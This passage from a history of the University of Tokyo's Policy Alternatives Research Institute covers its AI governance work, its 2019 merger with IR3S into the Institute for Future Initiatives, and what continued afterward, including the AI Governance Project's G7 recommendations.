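In the grant's first year, the team helped pay for the May workshop and studied how countries including Britain and the United Arab Emirates were dealing with AI-assisted disinformation. It also brought together people from universities, companies and government to discuss *Ethically Aligned Design*, guidelines from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers. Ema and Katsue Nagakura published the results, and Ema wrote a book on living with AI. Because AI affected so many fields, the team decided to concentrate on medicine and the public sector the following year.

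The archive list doesn't include this late work because its latest paper dates from June 2017. But its recommendations run to March 2019, and PARI added none on AI after Watanabe's. IFI issued the next AI recommendations in 2020.

In *AI and Technology Assessment* (2018), Shiroyama brought AI together with his older interest in technology assessment. One issue he identified was the relationship between developers and users, since users may supply the data an AI system learns from. Another was the transition period, when people who use AI must live alongside people who do not. He also considered how AI might affect political decisions.

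His main example was an assessment by a research institute of Japan's communications ministry. It covered AI more broadly than most other assessments, and the institute kept some distance from the people developing and using the technology. That distance makes it easier to be impartial, but an assessor also needs to know what developers are doing.

The paper offers almost the same institutional options as in December 2010, with the national body serving either parliament or the executive. Eight years later, Japan still had no permanent national body to assess the new technology Shiroyama was examining.

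## Why was it merged into the Institute for Future Initiatives in 2019, and what carried on?

PARI and IR3S jointly announced their merger on 1 March 2019. According to the University of Tokyo's announcement, IFI would start on 1 April under Kiichi Fujiwara, PARI's director. A symposium on 8 March marked the launch, with half an hour set aside beforehand for Fujiwara to explain the plan to journalists. IFI opened on 1 April as planned.

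The announcement and the University of Tokyo's 2026 institutional outline use the term 組織統合, "organisational integration". The outline's chart of how departments developed shows PARI and IR3S leading into IFI. "Merger" is more accurate than "absorption" because a new centre replaced both bodies.

In the spring of 2019, PARI's director was in charge of IFI, enquiries about the symposium went to PARI's office, and IFI's Japanese name differed from PARI's by one word, with "future" (未来) in place of "policy" (政策). This could easily have looked like a PARI takeover of IR3S, but by 2023 IFI had a director who came from IR3S.

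### The other party, and its ties with PARI

The university set up IR3S, the older of the two, in August 2005, four months after Hiroshi Komiyama became president. Its field was sustainability science, the study of how societies can meet their needs without ruining the natural systems they depend on. IR3S founded an academic journal, *Sustainability Science*, and supported some of the research and administration of Future Earth, a large international research project, according to the Institute for Future Initiatives' *About IFI*. PARI had no field or journal of its own, but it had more practice at turning research into proposals for officials.

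Staff already moved between PARI and IR3S. In March 2019, six IR3S academics had PARI affiliations. They included Taikan Oki, an expert on global water resources who was also an assistant secretary-general of the United Nations, and Kensuke Fukushi, a civil engineer who had joined IR3S in its first year. PARI's researchers also wrote for IR3S's journal. In May 2018, PARI reported that Masahiro Sugiyama, one of its associate professors, had shared the journal's best paper award for a list of 40 research questions on climate engineering, or deliberate intervention in the climate to counter global warming.

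PARI's programme had been moving in the same direction. Its tenth-anniversary conference, held on 14 February 2018, was about achieving the Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs). The title, "Sustainability and International Relations", combined IR3S's subject with Fujiwara's. Two months later PARI advertised a symposium on the SDGs with the UN Industrial Development Organization, and that October it received a visit from the World Bank's senior vice president for the UN's 2030 agenda. A week before the merger announcement, it was advertising a job in a research unit on the SDGs.

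### The official reasons

IFI presents the merger as a response to worsening environmental damage and resource depletion, and to regional inequality, religious conflict, refugee problems and financial crises that had become more complex. Governments and companies were starting to act on the SDGs, and society expected more from universities. PARI and IR3S worked in complementary fields, and each had a wide international network. Merging them was meant to create a stronger hub for academic knowledge and a stronger link between the university and the public.

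Most of this is an argument for cooperation, and the two bodies were already cooperating. It doesn't explain why they had to become one.

A more specific reason is that IFI was to be a core body of the Future Society Initiative, through which the university promotes work on the SDGs across its departments. The merger combined IR3S's subject with PARI's kind of output, both of which suited that purpose. A single centre presumably also needed only one director, one committee and one office, but there is no mention of savings in the official accounts.

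There appears to be no public account of the merger from outside the university or from a staff member who disagreed with it, so whether money or internal politics played a part is guesswork. The university's leaders probably understood what PARI did, since the president at the time, Makoto Gonokami, had been one of its first faculty delegates.

### From policy options to visions of the future

IFI kept the core of PARI's mission. It makes policy recommendations and promises "research-based alternatives", though these are for "creating our future society" rather than for a particular policy decision. It also makes "social recommendations", which its website lists separately.

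The March 2019 announcement described three approaches, each with an English label:

- **Inclusive:** IFI would look for hidden future risks as well as obvious ones, and picture a society with room for people whom present institutions hold back, including future generations.
- **Fundamental:** Besides working on particular problems in medicine, energy or security, IFI would ask what it means to be human and what society ought to be like.
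- **Innovative:** IFI would propose technologies, industrial structures and visions for a better society, and work with companies, government and citizens to achieve them.

The inclusive approach returns to the Action Plan's original argument for a think tank, which was that academics can foresee problems that society is ignoring. The fundamental approach is further from PARI's practice, because Shiroyama had left questions of value to society, while IFI proposed to work on them itself.

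PARI's founding rule was to set out, for each option, the trade-offs between different values and ideas of society. In 2019, the innovative approach of the Institute for Future Initiatives (IFI) was to make proposals that took account of (踏まえ) these trade-offs. In IFI's 2023 brochure, *Creating a Sustainable Future Society*, its proposals were to break through (打破し) them. A centre that expects to overcome trade-offs has less reason to list them. The new verb may just be promotional language, but IFI's mission statement doesn't repeat PARI's rule either.

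IFI also planned to look much further ahead, starting from the SDGs and Society 5.0 (the Japanese government's vision of a society that combines cyberspace with the physical world) and adding visions on a scale of centuries. According to the announcement, thinking about sustainability over such a period requires learning from hundreds or even thousands of years of human, environmental and technological history. Familiar concepts such as "environment", "life and death" and "happiness" might then need rebuilding. IFI would discuss what it means to be human in an age of AI and post-capitalism, and present several scenarios for the future.

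This is much closer to Sakata's 2016 message about the limits of capitalism than to Morita's promise of better data. Several scenarios still offer alternatives, but a vision for the next century is of little use to an official drafting next year's budget. The second part of the plan, joint research on present problems such as medicine, energy and security, left more room for PARI's kind of work.

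The third strand was training. Under Sakata, PARI had offered a place for research in a leadership programme. IFI was to train people through a graduate programme on creating future society, which the University of Tokyo built by extending a 2018 programme to the whole university. The graduate programme focuses on water and sanitation, energy, cities, and industry and infrastructure.

### How IFI organised the work

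IFI had seven research divisions until April 2023, when it cut them to four. Fukushi, by then its director, explained in the brochure that he wanted researchers to mix more and each division to produce more and become better known. He also expected fewer divisions to give IFI a clearer direction. The divisions' descriptions suggest where PARI's subjects now belong:

| PARI research area | Closest IFI division since April 2023 |
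|---|---|
| Security; sustainable development | Global Governance |
| Medicine and health | Co-creation of Communities |
| Innovation policy; risk and technology governance | Innovation and Governance |
| Collaborative and sponsored research | Collaborative / Sponsored Research |
| Universities and society | No clear equivalent |

Research units still do the research inside each division, as they did at PARI. *Interlinkages and Innovation for Future Societies* (2026), a recruitment notice from IFI and the Toyota Foundation, mentions only the first three divisions. IFI's website still lists the fourth, so the notice may have left it out only because the advertised post could not belong to it.

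Medicine lost the most prominence. It was PARI's largest subject in 2009, but in IFI's description of the communities division, health is one item in a list that also includes energy, recycling, ecosystems and local culture.

IFI expanded the environmental work in 2020 by opening the Center for Global Commons, which studies how to look after the natural systems that support human prosperity and how to change the energy, food and urban systems that put pressure on them. The centre has published a framework for this work and held seminars in Japan's pavilion at COP27, the 2022 UN climate conference.

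IFI's first years are hard to compare with PARI's because the pandemic forced IFI to limit fieldwork and joint projects with local governments and foreign institutes for most of its first four years. It turned to simulations and theory instead, although it was meant to work closely with the public.

### Who stayed

Fujiwara was still IFI's director when he spoke at a University of Tokyo conference in December 2020, according to Tokyo Forum's *FUJIWARA Kiichi* (2020). He has since become a visiting professor there. Fukushi remained director in early 2026, according to the Institute for Future Initiatives' *Organization* page. Sakata was a vice director and Shiroyama sat on the steering committee, so two of PARI's four directors were still helping to run IFI.

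The committee had 22 members, almost twice as many as PARI's last committee. Fourteen had IFI titles and eight came from elsewhere in the university. One of the eight was from the Graduate School of Medicine, which had regained a seat.

Many researchers stayed as well. At least 13 of the 40 people on IFI's faculty list in January 2026 had been on PARI's list in March 2019, three of them as professors from IR3S. That is a high proportion after almost seven years, especially as many of the posts were fixed-term. Toshiya Watanabe, whose unit wrote the fifteen patent proposals, also stayed.

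IFI also continued to work on subjects that would have fitted PARI's programme. In late 2023 it held seminars on intellectual property and open science, and on the diplomacy of hydrogen energy. In March 2025 its news covered a working paper on Xi Jinping's military reforms, a workshop with an Indian centre for Chinese studies and a lecture on managing employees' health.

### AI governance after the merger

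The technology governance unit continued inside IFI, and AI became a larger part of its work. Its AI Governance Project dates from 2018, PARI's last full year. Arisa Ema, formerly of PARI, led it as an associate professor at IFI. The University of Tokyo's *AI Governance Project* page lists study groups on subjects such as AI in medicine and the risks of AI services. It also lists partners including the Toyota Foundation, the consultancy Deloitte Tohmatsu and the electronics company NEC.

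In March 2023 the project published recommendations for that year's G7 summit in Japan, *AI ガバナンス協調への道筋* (2023). It proposed two principles. Developers and users of AI should respect human rights and democratic values, and those putting AI principles into practice should respect the institutions and culture of each place and field where people use the technology. The project then asked the G7 to cooperate in four areas:

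- International standards for managing AI's risks, along with ways to share good practice and reports of accidents.
- Research, policy and practice on how people and AI systems work together.
- Training for those who develop, govern or use AI.
- Forums where governments, companies, researchers and citizens could respond quickly to new developments.

A supplement on generative AI warned that very strict rules early on could keep small companies out and leave a few large ones in control of the market.

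The project had interviewed experts in Japan and abroad and held an international round table on 6 March. This gave the recommendations a broad base, but they set out only one programme, without the rival options and drawbacks that PARI's rule required. They followed the other founding rule better than the patent proposals of 2009 had, since the unit and the project put their names on the cover. The project also named its funding sources, which PARI's founding leaflet had not required. One was the research grant that Shiroyama's team had won in 2018. Some of the content came from joint research with companies and public officials, who know how such systems work in practice but may also have to follow the rules.

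The recommendations were number 21 in IFI's series. PARI had reached 25 in ten years, so IFI evidently restarted the numbering and was publishing about twice as fast. But IFI was also larger, and the number of publications doesn't measure their influence.

Between December 2024 and July 2025 the project held five panel discussions on how Japanese companies should prepare for the European Union's AI Act. It also organised one on the reporting framework of the Hiroshima AI Process, a G7 scheme under which AI developers disclose how they manage risks. By March 2026 IFI listed Ema under Tokyo College, another University of Tokyo institute, but still counted Ema as an affiliated member. The theme of IFI's 2026 symposium on the SDGs was AI and sustainability, which combined an interest from PARI's later years with the main subject of IR3S.

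### PARI's archive

IFI keeps PARI's old website as an archive under its own web address, and links to a similar archive for IR3S. PARI's English news page ends on 12 March 2019 with two reports from the security unit. The page also has a notice for a workshop titled "How do think tanks matter in Japan?" on 28 February, the day before the merger announcement.
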